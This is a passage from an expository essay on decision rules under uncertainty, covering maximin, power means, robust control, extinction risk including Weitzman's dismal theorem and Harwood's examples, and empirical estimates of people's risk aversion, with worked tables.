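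The second and third conditions already provide much of the case for maximin. In the table of decisions, suppose that losing 700 dollars would be a disaster and that everything above 500 dollars adds at most 1 per cent of the benefit of avoiding that disaster. A person who maximises expected utility then also chooses C, unless the chance of the first circumstance is below about 1 per cent. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin is reasonable where expected utility agrees with it. But Rawls's first condition still matters, because someone who can't estimate the chance of disaster at all can't tell whether it is below 1 per cent. Rawls also assumed that the people choosing don't know their own utilities, so they couldn't do the calculation even if they knew the chances.

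Rawls himself raised a further difficulty. Suppose one option pays 0 or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second for every n, even when n is a million and the guarantee is one millionth. He replied that such choices don't arise in real societies, where raising the prospects of the better-off also tends to improve those of the worst-off. This reply may defend his principle of justice, but it doesn't help someone who uses maximin for gambles, since gambles with large prizes and nearly equal worst cases are easy to find.

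### Which disasters make the list

Harsanyi's example assumes, in brackets, that the traveller has no chance of dying soon for any other reason. Without this assumption, maximin gives a different answer.

| Outcomes considered | Worst in New York | Worst in Chicago | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two jobs | poor job | excellent job | Chicago |
| Also a plane crash | poor job | death | New York |
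| Also fatal accidents in New York | death | death | neither |

When the worst outcomes tie, a common remedy is to compare the second-worst. In the last row, that means comparing a poor job with an excellent one, so she goes to Chicago after all. The possibility of a tie also weakens Harsanyi's joke about crossing the street. A person who stays at home could die in a fire, so maximin keeps her indoors only if she leaves fires out of the possible outcomes.

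In practice, then, whoever lists the possible outcomes may determine the decision. If the list is complete, most options share the same terrible worst case, so the rule rarely distinguishes between them. Shortening the list means choosing which outcomes to leave out. The obvious way is to omit those below some probability, such as one in a million, but that makes the choice depend on probabilities again, and crudely. With that cutoff, the traveller stays in New York if the risk of a crash is 1.1 in a million but goes if it is 0.9 in a million.

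Rawls acknowledged a similar problem. The people in his thought experiment can't list the possible circumstances or foresee the outcome of each choice, so he described their reasoning as only analogous to maximin. With Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the problem is deciding which probability distributions to include in the set. If the set includes every possible distribution, the rule becomes the ordinary minimum, and if it includes only one, the rule becomes expected utility. Someone who uses the rule to advise others therefore needs to explain why they chose that set.

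### Negative exponents as a softened minimum

A power mean with a finite negative exponent gives a lot of weight to bad outcomes but still takes account of how likely they are. If m is the worst outcome and π its probability, the worst future alone contributes πmᵖ to the average of the powers, which leads to the limits given earlier:

m ≤ Mₚ ≤ π^(1/p) · m

The table gives the factor π^(1/p), which is the most by which the mean can exceed the worst outcome.

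| Exponent p | Worst outcome has a 50% chance | 1% chance | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| −2 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 |
| −10 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| −100 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

At p = −10, the mean cannot exceed about four times the value of an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, however good the other outcomes are. Lowering that limit to twice the outcome's value requires an exponent of about −20.

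These are upper limits, and the effect of a rare disaster can be much smaller than they suggest. Suppose a person will have 100 units unless a one-in-a-million disaster leaves her with 10. The prospect is worth the following sure amounts:

| Exponent p | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| −1 | 99.999 |
| −3 | 99.97 |
| −5 | 98.1 |
| −6 | 89.1 |
| −10 | 39.8 |
| −100 | 11.5 |
| −∞ | 10 |

Suppose someone faces a one-in-a-million risk of losing 90 per cent of what she has. The risk hardly affects the power mean at exponents down to about −5, but its effect grows quickly below that. At p = −6, dividing what she has by 10 multiplies the disaster's term in the mean by 10⁶, which cancels its one-in-a-million probability, so the disaster counts about as much as the outcome in which she loses nothing. At p = −10 she would give up 60 per cent of everything she has to remove the risk. Few people would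 do that, so −10 is too low for most purposes, even though it is far from minus infinity.

Rawls's sequence also shows the effect of softening the minimum. Suppose that the person already has 1 unit, which keeps every outcome above zero, and that the two payments are equally likely. The riskier option then leaves her with 1 or 1 + n, and the safer one with 1 + 1/n or 2. With the minimum, she prefers the safer option for every n, but with a power mean she prefers the riskier one once n exceeds 2 at an exponent of 0, 3 at −1, and about 10,200 at −10.

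### An opponent who distorts the probabilities

A negative exponent can also describe a person who doesn't fully trust her probabilities. Imagine an opponent who can replace the true probabilities π with distorted ones q, in order to make the expected logarithm of the outcome as low as possible. He pays a penalty that depends on how far he distorts them. The measure of distortion is relative entropy:

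D(q‖π) = q₁ ln(q₁/π₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/πₙ)

It is zero when q and π are the same and positive otherwise. For any negative exponent, the logarithm of the power mean is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

ln Mₚ = min over q of { q₁ ln x₁ + … + qₙ ln xₙ + D(q‖π)/|p| }

To prove this, let q\* be the list of probabilities πᵢxᵢᵖ/Mₚᵖ. They sum to 1, because Mₚᵖ is the sum of the terms πᵢxᵢᵖ. Taking logarithms gives

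ln q\*ᵢ = ln πᵢ − |p| ln xᵢ + |p| ln Mₚ

Putting this into the definition of D(q‖q\*) and rearranging gives, for every q,

q₁ ln x₁ + … + qₙ ln xₙ + D(q‖π)/|p| = ln Mₚ + D(q‖q\*)/|p|

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q\*. The opponent therefore does best by choosing q\*, which makes his total ln Mₚ.

For the 1.5/0.6 coin at p = −1, the opponent weights each side by its probability divided by its outcome. Heads gets 0.5/1.5, or 0.333, and tails gets 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. Dividing each weight by their sum gives chances of about 0.29 for heads and 0.71 for tails. The table compares this with other distortions.

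| Distorted chance of tails | Expected logarithm | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.053 | 0 | −0.053 |
| 71% | −0.249 | 0.095 | −0.154 |
| 90% | −0.419 | 0.368 | −0.051 |
| 100% | −0.511 | 0.693 | 0.182 |

The lowest total is −0.154, the logarithm of the coin's harmonic mean, 0.857. These distorted chances apply to percentage changes: raising the payoff on tails by 1 per cent raises the coin's certainty equivalent by about 0.71 per cent. The adjusted chances used earlier to price small trades, which put tails at 86 per cent for the same exponent, apply to changes in dollars.

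As p goes to minus infinity, the mean approaches the minimum and the opponent's penalty shrinks to zero, so he can move all the probability to the worst future. But he can't use a future whose true probability is zero, because the relative entropy would then be infinite. For finite negative p, if he puts everything on a worst future with probability π, his penalty is ln(1/π)/|p|, so the mean can be no higher than π^(1/p) times the outcome there.

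For exponents between 0 and 1, the formula takes a maximum instead of a minimum and subtracts the penalty for distorting the probabilities. The opponent is now a friend who shifts probability towards good futures. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 therefore acts as if they were more optimistic than a Kelly bettor.

### Robust control

Robust control began in engineering as a way to design rules that still work tolerably when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent apply it to economic decisions. Their decision maker has a baseline set of probabilities but fears that they may be mistaken, so she considers the distortion that minimises her expected utility plus a penalty of ξ times its relative entropy. With utility U, the result is

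−ξ ln E[e^(−U/ξ)]

If U is the logarithm of the outcome and ξ is 1/|p|, this is the logarithm of the power mean. A very large ξ penalises distortion so heavily that she maximises expected utility, which here is the Kelly rule. As ξ approaches zero, she judges by the worst case. If U is money instead of its logarithm, the formula gives the exponential certainty equivalent.

*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) describes a long-known connection between robust control and risk-sensitive control. Two people may both use the harmonic mean, one because she trusts the probabilities and dislikes bad outcomes, and the other because she accepts the Kelly rule but doubts the probabilities. We can't tell them apart from any single set of choices with fixed probabilities. But they should respond differently to evidence. After watching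 the coin land 10,000 times, the doubter has reason to move towards the Kelly rule, while the person who dislikes bad outcomes has no reason to change.

*Robust estimation and control under commitment* suggests a way to decide how much doubt is reasonable. It uses relative entropy to describe models that are hard to distinguish statistically from the one a person trusts. For the coin, a distortion to 71 per cent tails has a relative entropy of 0.095. If the coin really were that biased, each toss would add 0.095 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bias. The odds would go from even to 20 to 1 in about 32 tosses. Anyone who has seen hundreds of tosses has little reason to worry about a bias that large.

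The bias she guards against is much smaller if she can choose her stake. At p = −1 she puts about 12.5 per cent of her money at risk, so the two outcomes differ less and the opponent gains less by distorting the chances. He lowers the chance of heads only to 47.2 per cent, which is also the share of heads that Eden and colleagues found to dominate the long-run evaluation at this exponent. Detecting such a bias with odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,900 tosses, so a bettor who has seen only a few hundred can reasonably stake about half the Kelly amount, even if she is no more risk-averse than the Kelly rule implies.

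She could also replace the penalty with a fixed limit on relative entropy, which gives a set of plausible probabilities. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates such games against an opponent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. With a limit of 0.095, the opponent can raise the chance of tails to 71 per cent without penalty. Someone with logarithmic utility then values the full coin toss at 78 cents, compared with 86 cents under the penalty.

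Hansen and Sargent warn that the worst-case probabilities are not beliefs, since they depend on the decision and the utility function, but still recommend inspecting them. Doing so is a useful check on a proposed exponent. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster that destroys 90 per cent of what a person has, the opponent raises its chance to 0.1 per cent at p = −3, 9 per cent at −5 and 99.99 per cent at −10. Someone who lowers the exponent to one of these values only because her estimates may be wrong would have to think an error of the corresponding size is possible.

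## Dealing with ruin and extinction

A bankrupt person can sometimes start again, but a population that has died out cannot. Power means with positive exponents treat such an outcome, a zero with no way back, very differently from the rest of the family. Suppose that ruin has probability r and that every other future leaves a total of y. If the exponent p is positive, the zero adds nothing to the average of the powers, so the mean is

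(1 − r)^(1/p) · y

A 1 per cent chance of ruin lowers the power mean by 1 per cent at p = 1, 2 per cent at p = 0.5, nearly 10 per cent at p = 0.1 and 63 per cent at p = 0.01. At p = 0 or below, any chance of ruin makes the mean zero. When p is positive and the chance of ruin, r, is much smaller than p, the reduction is about r/p, so the same small risk lowers the mean about ten times as much at p = 0.1 as it does under expected value (p = 1).

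### Doubling a population or ending it

Harwood imagines a wizard who makes an offer to a planet of a million people. If they accept, their population doubles with probability q and otherwise dies out. If they decline, it stays the same. With a positive exponent p, they should accept when q · 2ᵖ > 1, or q > 2^(−p). If success multiplies the population by k instead of 2, q must exceed k^(−p).

| Exponent p | Chance of success needed to double | To grow tenfold | To grow a million-fold |
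|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 87% |
| 0 or below | no risk is acceptable | no risk is acceptable | no risk is acceptable |

Harwood thinks few people would take the 51 per cent gamble that expected value recommends if losing meant extinction. Pooling can't help, because there are no other Earths to share the losses with.

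A small positive exponent looks like a sensible compromise in the first column but less sensible in the last. With an exponent of 0.1, people should accept a nearly three-in-four chance of extinction if success would multiply the population by a million.

### Breaking the tie between two extinction risks

Taken literally, the geometric mean has the opposite fault. An option with a 1 per cent chance of extinction and one with a 99 per cent chance both have a mean of zero, so they tie. Harwood calls this deeply unintuitive and breaks the tie with a limit. Replace extinction by a small fraction ε of the starting population. Suppose one option leads there with probability r and otherwise multiplies the population by a, while the other leads there with probability s and otherwise multiplies it by b. The ratio of their geometric means is

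a^(1−r) ε^r / (b^(1−s) ε^s)

As ε shrinks, the ratio goes to zero if r is greater than s and to infinity if r is smaller. So the option with the lower risk of extinction is better, whatever a and b are. If the risks are equal, ε cancels and the option with more growth is better.

In the limit, the geometric mean becomes a two-stage rule that first minimises the chance of extinction, then compares geometric means among any options that tie. Ranking the options at each small ε gives the same rule for negative exponents. This ranking doesn't help someone who uses the minimum, because ε is the worst outcome of both options, however likely it is.

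The tie-break also removes a violation of the independence axiom. Two million people for certain are better than one million for certain, but if each prospect is mixed with a 1 per cent chance of extinction, both have a geometric mean of zero and so rank equally. Under the two-stage rule, the prospect with the larger population is still better.

Geometric averaging still violates continuity. In Harwood's example, one option is certain to reduce the population to 0.1 per cent of its size. The other has a 10^−100000 chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone likes. The geometric averager chooses the first, and would do so however small the chance of extinction became, as long as it stayed above zero. Continuity requires that some chance above zero make the two options equally good.

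This verdict depends on assigning extinction a value of exactly zero. If the unlikely disaster left one survivor out of a million, the geometric averager would choose the second option. She would also accept the wizard's offer to double the population if it carried up to a 4.8 per cent chance of leaving one survivor, but she would refuse it if it carried any chance of leaving none. One survivor can't keep a species going, so the usual reason for treating extinction as special, that nobody can recover from it, applies to both disasters. She could set the zero at the smallest population that can recover, but then her choices would change just as abruptly at that point.

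### Can anyone exploit the breach?

Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that together leave her worse off. Harwood, citing Johan Gustafsson's book on money pumps, says that breaches of the other axioms can lead to a guaranteed loss. A breach of continuity can't guarantee a loss, but an exploiter can make one as close to certain as he likes. The person who gives up 99.9 per cent of the population to avoid a 10^−100000 risk is almost sure to end up worse off.

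Suppose a million people face a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, and someone offers to halve the risk each time they give up half their population. Under the two-stage rule, they should keep accepting. After ten trades, fewer than a thousand people remain, and their risk is about one in a trillion. Their choices are consistent, because each trade lowers the risk of extinction and they rank that above everything else, so the money pump shows only how extreme that ranking is.

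A more practical difficulty is that almost any large decision slightly changes the chance of extinction. Two tax policies will hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the first stage would settle nearly every choice and the geometric mean would almost never be used. Nobody can estimate such tiny differences, so the choice would rest on guesses. Harwood considers this problem symmetrical to expected value's problem with tiny chances of enormous gains, and notes that some philosophers have considered giving up continuity. The comparison is fair, but it is a reason to look for a rule that has neither problem.

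### One exposure and many

Someone who faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction once has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. If she faces that risk independently in every round, her chance of surviving them all falls below one half after 69 rounds, to about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100, and to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a round, her chance is about 90 per cent after 100 rounds and 37 per cent after 1,000.

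Positive exponents don't prevent this. If the wizard repeats his offer with a 1 per cent risk each time, someone with an exponent of 0.1 should accept every time. Each acceptance raises her certainty equivalent by about 81 per cent, while the chance that anyone is still alive tends to zero. Harwood makes this objection to expected value, under which a person keeps accepting 51 per cent gambles until she destroys everything. The objection applies to every positive exponent if the risk is small enough.

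Over an unlimited future, even Harwood's tie-break can fail. A constant risk of 1 per cent a century and a constant risk of 0.01 per cent both make eventual extinction certain, so they tie again. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent. A policy that keeps reducing the risk can therefore make permanent survival possible, which a policy with a low but constant risk cannot do.

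Extinction can also result from a series of gambles in which no single outcome is zero, so a check for ruin has to cover the whole series. In another of Harwood's cases, the 1.5/0.6 coin multiplies a population once a generation. If a planet starts with a million people, its typical population falls below one after about 260 generations, but its expected population after 300 is over two trillion.

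### The dismal theorem

Economists found the same division among power means while studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers a society that consumes 1 unit today and an uncertain amount c in about two centuries. He asks how much the society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit then. With a power utility function, the answer is proportional to the expected value of c^(p−1), which depends heavily on futures where c is close to zero.

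If the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this expectation is finite. But scientists must estimate the spread from limited evidence. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible makes extreme outcomes more likely, and the expectation becomes infinite at every exponent below 1. Weitzman explains that as a disaster gets larger, its probability falls like a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so no finite amount of data changes the result.

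To get finite answers, Weitzman introduces a floor, a level of consumption at which civilisation dies. He derives it from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. A λ of 100 means giving up about 1 per cent of consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance. For negative exponents, the floor is

(1 + |p|λ)^(−1/|p|)

At p = −1, which Weitzman considers plausible, the floor is about 0.01 if λ is 100 and 0.001 if λ is 1,000. His "dismal theorem" is that the value of a future unit grows without limit as λ does. He therefore thinks a floor only replaces infinity with a large number, whose size depends on a parameter nobody understands well.

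In *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, Buchholz and Schymura (2010) describe the general problem that, with plausible risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate a decision even if its probability is negligible. They think that avoiding this "tyranny" requires implausibly low risk aversion, and that most alternatives to expected utility would make the problem worse by giving catastrophes more weight. In the 2012 journal version, they use "negligence" for the opposite fault, which occurs when risk aversion is low and a catastrophe stops mattering as its probability goes to zero.

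The charge of tyranny is the stronger of the two, because an effect that vanishes along with the probability can still be large at any probability people actually face. With a true zero and a positive exponent p, λ equals 1/p, so an exponent of 0.01 gives a λ of 100 without a floor. For modest gains and losses, someone with this exponent behaves almost exactly like a Kelly bettor. Evidence about ordinary risks can therefore hardly distinguish the two, and it isn't enough on its own to infer how heavily to weigh extinction.

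### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) sorts the replies to the theorem into three groups.

Some economists point out that an infinite value for the first extra unit doesn't mean that society should give up everything. Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is zero. Society doesn't discount the future and can set aside part of today's consumption in a form that is certain to survive. The first unit set aside is infinitely valuable at every exponent p below 1, but the best share to set aside is only about 0.01 per cent at p = 0.5, 0.07 per cent at p = 0 and 0.6 per cent at p = −1.

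Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can make such a transfer with certainty, since a climate catastrophe is conceivable under many policies. If policy can only change the probability of catastrophe, expected utility itself may be infinitely negative. For one widely used damage function and a common model of eventual warming, he finds that expected utility is finite only if the exponent is above −0.5. With the steeper damages that Weitzman estimated elsewhere, the exponent must be above about −0.15.

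Other critics deny that extreme warming is likely enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. A climate that is very sensitive to carbon dioxide also takes longer to reach its final temperature, so the warming possible by any given date may be limited. Millner thinks this argument may be right about temperature but not about consumption. The usual damage functions keep consumption above zero even at temperatures that would boil blood, but if consumption reaches zero at any temperature that has a positive probability, expected utility is infinitely negative at every exponent of 0 or below.

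The replies Millner finds convincing concern the utility function. He suggests adding a constant to consumption before taking the power, which makes the utility of zero consumption finite. At an exponent of −3, he finds that raising this constant from 0.004 to 4 times today's consumption lowers the value of a future unit by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further makes little difference. But using a constant that large means evaluating a starving society as if it had several times today's consumption in reserve, which is a large assumption to make for a stable answer. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) works out more generally which utility functions keep such calculations finite when extreme losses are relatively likely.

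Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky. When utility is bounded and one option is better than another, there is some probability so small that changing the outcomes of rarer events can't reverse the ranking. For example, if utility runs from 0 to 1 and the options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, changing the outcomes of both options in an event with a probability below 0.01 can't reverse their order. The threshold shrinks as the options get closer in expected utility or the range of utility gets wider, so a one-in-a-million risk may still be above it. Millner's conclusion that very unlikely catastrophes don't affect the choice of policy is therefore too strong.

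Chichilnisky sees this insensitivity as a defect. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) replaces the classic axioms with ones that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events.

Nordhaus has also argued that people pay little to guard against killer asteroids, so their aversion to catastrophe must be limited. Millner replies that society's aversion may be greater than any individual's. In his example, everyone's utility is finite at zero consumption, but some people are far more risk-averse than others. When a planner adds up their utilities, a tiny group of extremely risk-averse people can make the total infinitely negative.

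### Comparing the remedies

The wizard's offer also shows how the main remedies differ. Suppose the planet's present total is 1 and its people use the geometric mean for ordinary outcomes.

People who use the geometric mean could give extinction a small positive value, L, instead of zero. The largest risk of extinction they should accept for a chance to double the status quo is then ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln(1/L)). This is 13 per cent if L is 0.01 and 4.8 per cent if L is one millionth, or one person in a population of a million. To refuse a 1 per cent risk, they would need to set L below about 10^−30. An exponent of −1 lowers the largest acceptable risk much further, to 0.5 per cent if L is 0.01 and about one in two million if L is one millionth.

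Decision-makers could instead choose a finite value for ruin by asking how much of their total they would give up to avoid it. If they would give up 20 per cent to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the utility of extinction is ln 0.8 divided by 0.01, or about −22.3. At an exponent of 0, this is equivalent to a floor of about 2 × 10^−10, but it comes from a judgement that people can examine and dispute.

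People can first exclude every option whose probability of ruin exceeds a limit, such as 0.1 per cent, and then rank the remaining options by the geometric mean of the outcomes in which they survive.

A bounded scale replaces the geometric mean altogether. For example, a total of x could score x/(x + s), the same kind of function as the earlier one for saving lives. The present total scores half the maximum if s is 1, and 99 per cent of it if s is 0.01. Ranking by this score gives the same order as ranking by the harmonic mean of x + s, so it is a case of Millner's proposal.

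The table also shows how many times the people should accept a doubling with a 1 per cent risk if the wizard keeps offering it. The floors stay fixed as the population grows.

| Rule | Largest risk for a doubling | For a million-fold increase | Doublings accepted at 1% risk each | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.1, no remedy | 6.7% | 75% | no limit | tends to 0 |
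| Exponent 0, no remedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Floor of 0.01 | 13% | 75% | 93 | 39% |
| Floor of one millionth | 4.8% | 50% | 80 | 45% |
| Finite value of −22.3 | 3.0% | 38% | 67 | 51% |
| Cap of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Bounded scale, s = 1 | 25% | 50% | 6 | 94% |
| Bounded scale, s = 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0 | 100% |

With a floor or a finite value, the people eventually stop because they have more to lose each time, but by then they have run about an even chance of extinction or worse. On the bounded scale with s = 1, they accept a larger risk at first but stop much sooner, because further growth adds little to the score. The bound also limits the risk that any prize can justify. But they have to specify how much of all possible value they already have, and accept the other drawbacks of bounded utility.

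The cap is the only remedy that makes the acceptable risk independent of the size of the prize. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) derive a related rule from Chichilnisky's axioms and show that it is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome in a catastrophe. But a cap used alone gives no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. The people would prefer a doubling with a 0.09 per cent risk of extinction to a safe increase of 99 per cent. A cap on each decision also allows the risks to accumulate, as over the 1,000 rounds above. The cap therefore has to cover all the decisions together, which requires dividing the permitted risk among them.

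For someone who wants an exponent of 0 or below, assigning ruin a finite value is the easiest of these options to defend, because it makes explicit how much a reduction in risk is worth. If the possible gains are enormous or the offer may be repeated many times, she also needs to bound the scale or cap the total risk.

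## Setting the exponent from choices and surveys

A person who has decided what to measure can find her exponent by answering one question. Suppose a fair coin will either double everything she has or cut it by some fraction. How large a cut would leave her indifferent between tossing the coin and keeping what she has? If the cut leaves her with a fraction x of her total, indifference means that ½ · 2ᵖ + ½ · xᵖ = 1, so

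x = (2 − 2ᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = −1 this is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so she would risk losing up to a third of her total. At p = 0 the two outcomes must multiply to 1, so she would risk losing up to half. The table gives the largest acceptable cut for a doubling and for other gains.

| Exponent p | For a gain of 10% | For a gain of 50% | For a doubling | For a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% | everything |
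| 0.5 | 9.5% | 40% | 66% | everything |
| 0 | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 90% |
| −1 | 8.3% | 25% | 33% | 47% |
| −2 | 7.7% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| −9 | 4.9% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Questions about large gains measure the exponent more precisely. If someone answers 32 per cent instead of 33 for a doubling, the estimate of her exponent moves only from −1 to about −1.1. A slip of one percentage point for a gain of 10 per cent would move it from −1 to about −2.7.

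Asking about several gains also tests whether one exponent fits. A person might risk a third of her total for a doubling but only 5 per cent for a gain of 10 per cent. Her first answer implies an exponent of −1 and her second about −9, so no power mean of her total describes her. If her answer to the doubling question changes with her total, the total may be measured from the wrong zero. For example, if she would risk a third of 20,000 dollars but almost half of a million, an exponent of 0 fits both answers when we count only her money above the 10,000 dollars she needs to live on.

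### Rabin's argument about small bets

Many people would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility can't sensibly explain this. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility, never values a further dollar more than the one before it, and would turn the bet down however rich she was. Gaining 110 dollars then matters no more to her than losing 100, so the last dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar lost. Those two dollars are 210 dollars apart, so the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh each time her wealth rises by 210 dollars.

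These falls compound quickly. If a dollar is worth 1 to her now, the next 210 dollars are worth at most 210, the 210 after that at most 191, and so on. The endless series adds up to 2,310, so no gain can be worth more. The first 210 dollars she loses are worth at least 210 to her, the next 210 at least 231, and eight such losses together about 2,400. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or gaining any sum at all. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to 1,000 dollars.

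With a power mean, a single refusal produces a similar result. Someone with 100,000 dollars turns down the small bet only if her exponent is below about −90, and at that exponent no gain can make up for an even chance of losing 770 dollars. A Kelly bettor accepts the small bet once she has more than 1,100 dollars, and someone with an exponent of −1 accepts it once she has more than 2,200.

People who refuse small bets still buy houses and change jobs, so their refusals need another explanation. The usual one is loss aversion, which means judging a bet by itself and giving its losses more weight than its gains. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) cites a synthesis of earlier studies that puts this weight at around 2. Anyone who counts losses double refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110, whatever she owns. Her refusal is almost no evidence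 about her exponent, so she should estimate it from stakes large enough to change how she lives.

### Gambles over lifetime income

Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, put nearly the same question to people in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. Respondents imagined being their family's only earner, with a job that guaranteed their current income for life. They could swap it for an equally good job with an even chance of doubling their income and an even chance of cutting it by a third. Interviewers then asked those who accepted about a cut of a half, and those who refused about a cut of a fifth. The replies place each of about 11,700 people in a range of exponents.

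| Reply | Exponent p | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cut of a half | above 0 | 13% |
| Accepts a third, refuses a half | 0 to −1 | 11% |
| Accepts a fifth, refuses a third | −1 to −2.8 | 12% |
| Refuses a fifth | below −2.8 | 65% |

Taken at face value, the answers imply that most people are much more cautious than a Kelly bettor. But the question compares a familiar job with a new one, so some people may have refused because they dislike change. Others may have thought of their rent and bills. If unavoidable costs take up more than three quarters of someone's income, she should refuse a job that risks a cut of a fifth, even if she applies the geometric mean to what is left after those costs. Replies to hypothetical questions also depend on the wording, so the survey is better evidence of how much people differ than of a typical exponent.

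### Evidence from work and saving

People's actual decisions about work also involve a large share of lifetime income. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, starts from the effect of a 1 per cent rise in wages. An hour's work then buys 1 per cent more, but the worker is also richer, which lowers the value of each further purchase by γ per cent, where γ is relative risk aversion. The value of an extra hour's pay therefore changes by 1 − γ, or p, per cent. In this simple case, people work more when wages rise if their exponent is positive and less if it is negative.

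The simple case assumes that people have no other income and that spending is worth the same to them whether or not they are working. Chetty's full formula relaxes both assumptions. If working doesn't affect the value of spending, 33 sets of estimates of how work responds to wages and other income give exponents from 0.85 down to −0.78, with a mean of 0.29. Spending might be worth more to people in work, but studies find that people cut their spending by less than 10 per cent when they lose their jobs. Allowing for an effect of that size lowers the mean exponent to 0.03. An exponent below −1 would require wage rises to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies found.

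This is good evidence about how fast the value of extra money declines as people get richer, but it is evidence about caution only if people maximise expected utility. Chetty notes that studies of insurance and asset markets imply much more caution, and concludes that the standard model fails to explain many choices under uncertainty.

The most recent synthesis, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), pools 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. The studies infer risk aversion from how people's spending moves with the returns on their investments, and they measure it separately from people's willingness to shift spending from one year to another. After correction for publication bias, the mean estimate of the exponent is 0 in economics and between −1 and −6 in finance.

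The correction makes a large difference. Without it, the means in the 2022 version correspond to exponents of −6.5 in economics and −44 in finance. Elminejad and colleagues explain that a researcher who finds that people like risk will suspect a mistake and try another method, whereas an estimate that overstates risk aversion by the same amount attracts less suspicion. Noise therefore pushes the published average towards caution. The result also depends on the correction technique. For finance, five techniques give exponents from about 0.4 to −10, a range too wide to help much in choosing an exponent.

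Economists often assume in their models that people are more cautious than this evidence supports. The most common of 446 such assumed values corresponds to an exponent of −9, while the most common estimate corresponds to 0. A person with an exponent of −9 would refuse to risk more than about 7 per cent of her wealth for an even chance of doubling it.

Interest rates may narrow the range further. The economist Robert Lucas used a formula in which the interest rate equals people's impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. If savings return 5 per cent after tax, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and impatience can't be negative, γ is at most 2.5 and the exponent is at least −1.5. But in *Substitution and Risk Aversion* (2005), Benjamin Eden objects that people can dislike fluctuations without disliking risk. Someone may hate an income that rises and falls every year because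 she would have to keep moving house. She might still accept a single gamble over her lifetime income if she learned the result before choosing a home or deciding how many children to have.

Survey answers support this distinction. Barsky and colleagues found that people's tolerance for risk was essentially uncorrelated with their willingness to shift spending over time. We may therefore learn little from interest rates about how anyone should average over uncertain futures.

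### What experts recommend

Governments need a related number, the elasticity of marginal utility, when they compare costs today with benefits to later generations. If people in the future will be richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them, and the elasticity determines how much less. It plays the same part in the formula as relative risk aversion, so subtracting it from 1 gives an exponent.

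Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked 627 scholars who had published on discounting what value of this elasticity an international organisation should use for projects lasting more than a century. The 173 answers had a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35, which correspond to exponents of 0 and −0.35. They ranged from 0 to 5, which correspond to exponents of 1 (expected value) and −4.

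These figures are recommendations, whereas the others describe behaviour. But the elasticity can measure aversion to inequality between people, to uneven spending over time or to risk. The survey's wording probably led most respondents to think about inequality or time. A scholar could recommend an elasticity of 2 because she cares about the poor, without wanting governments to be equally cautious about uncertain projects.

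The table converts the main results and gives the cut that each exponent would make acceptable for an even chance of a doubling.

| Evidence | Relative risk aversion | Exponent p | Acceptable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty, mean if work doesn't affect the value of spending | 0.71 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Chetty, mean with the largest plausible effect | 0.97 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 1 | 0 | 50% |
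| Elminejad and colleagues, finance | 2 to 7 | −1 to −6 | 33% to 11% |
| Drupp and colleagues, mean recommendation | 1.35 | −0.35 | 43% |
| Barsky and colleagues, largest group | above 3.8 | below −2.8 | under 20% |

### Betting on a biased coin

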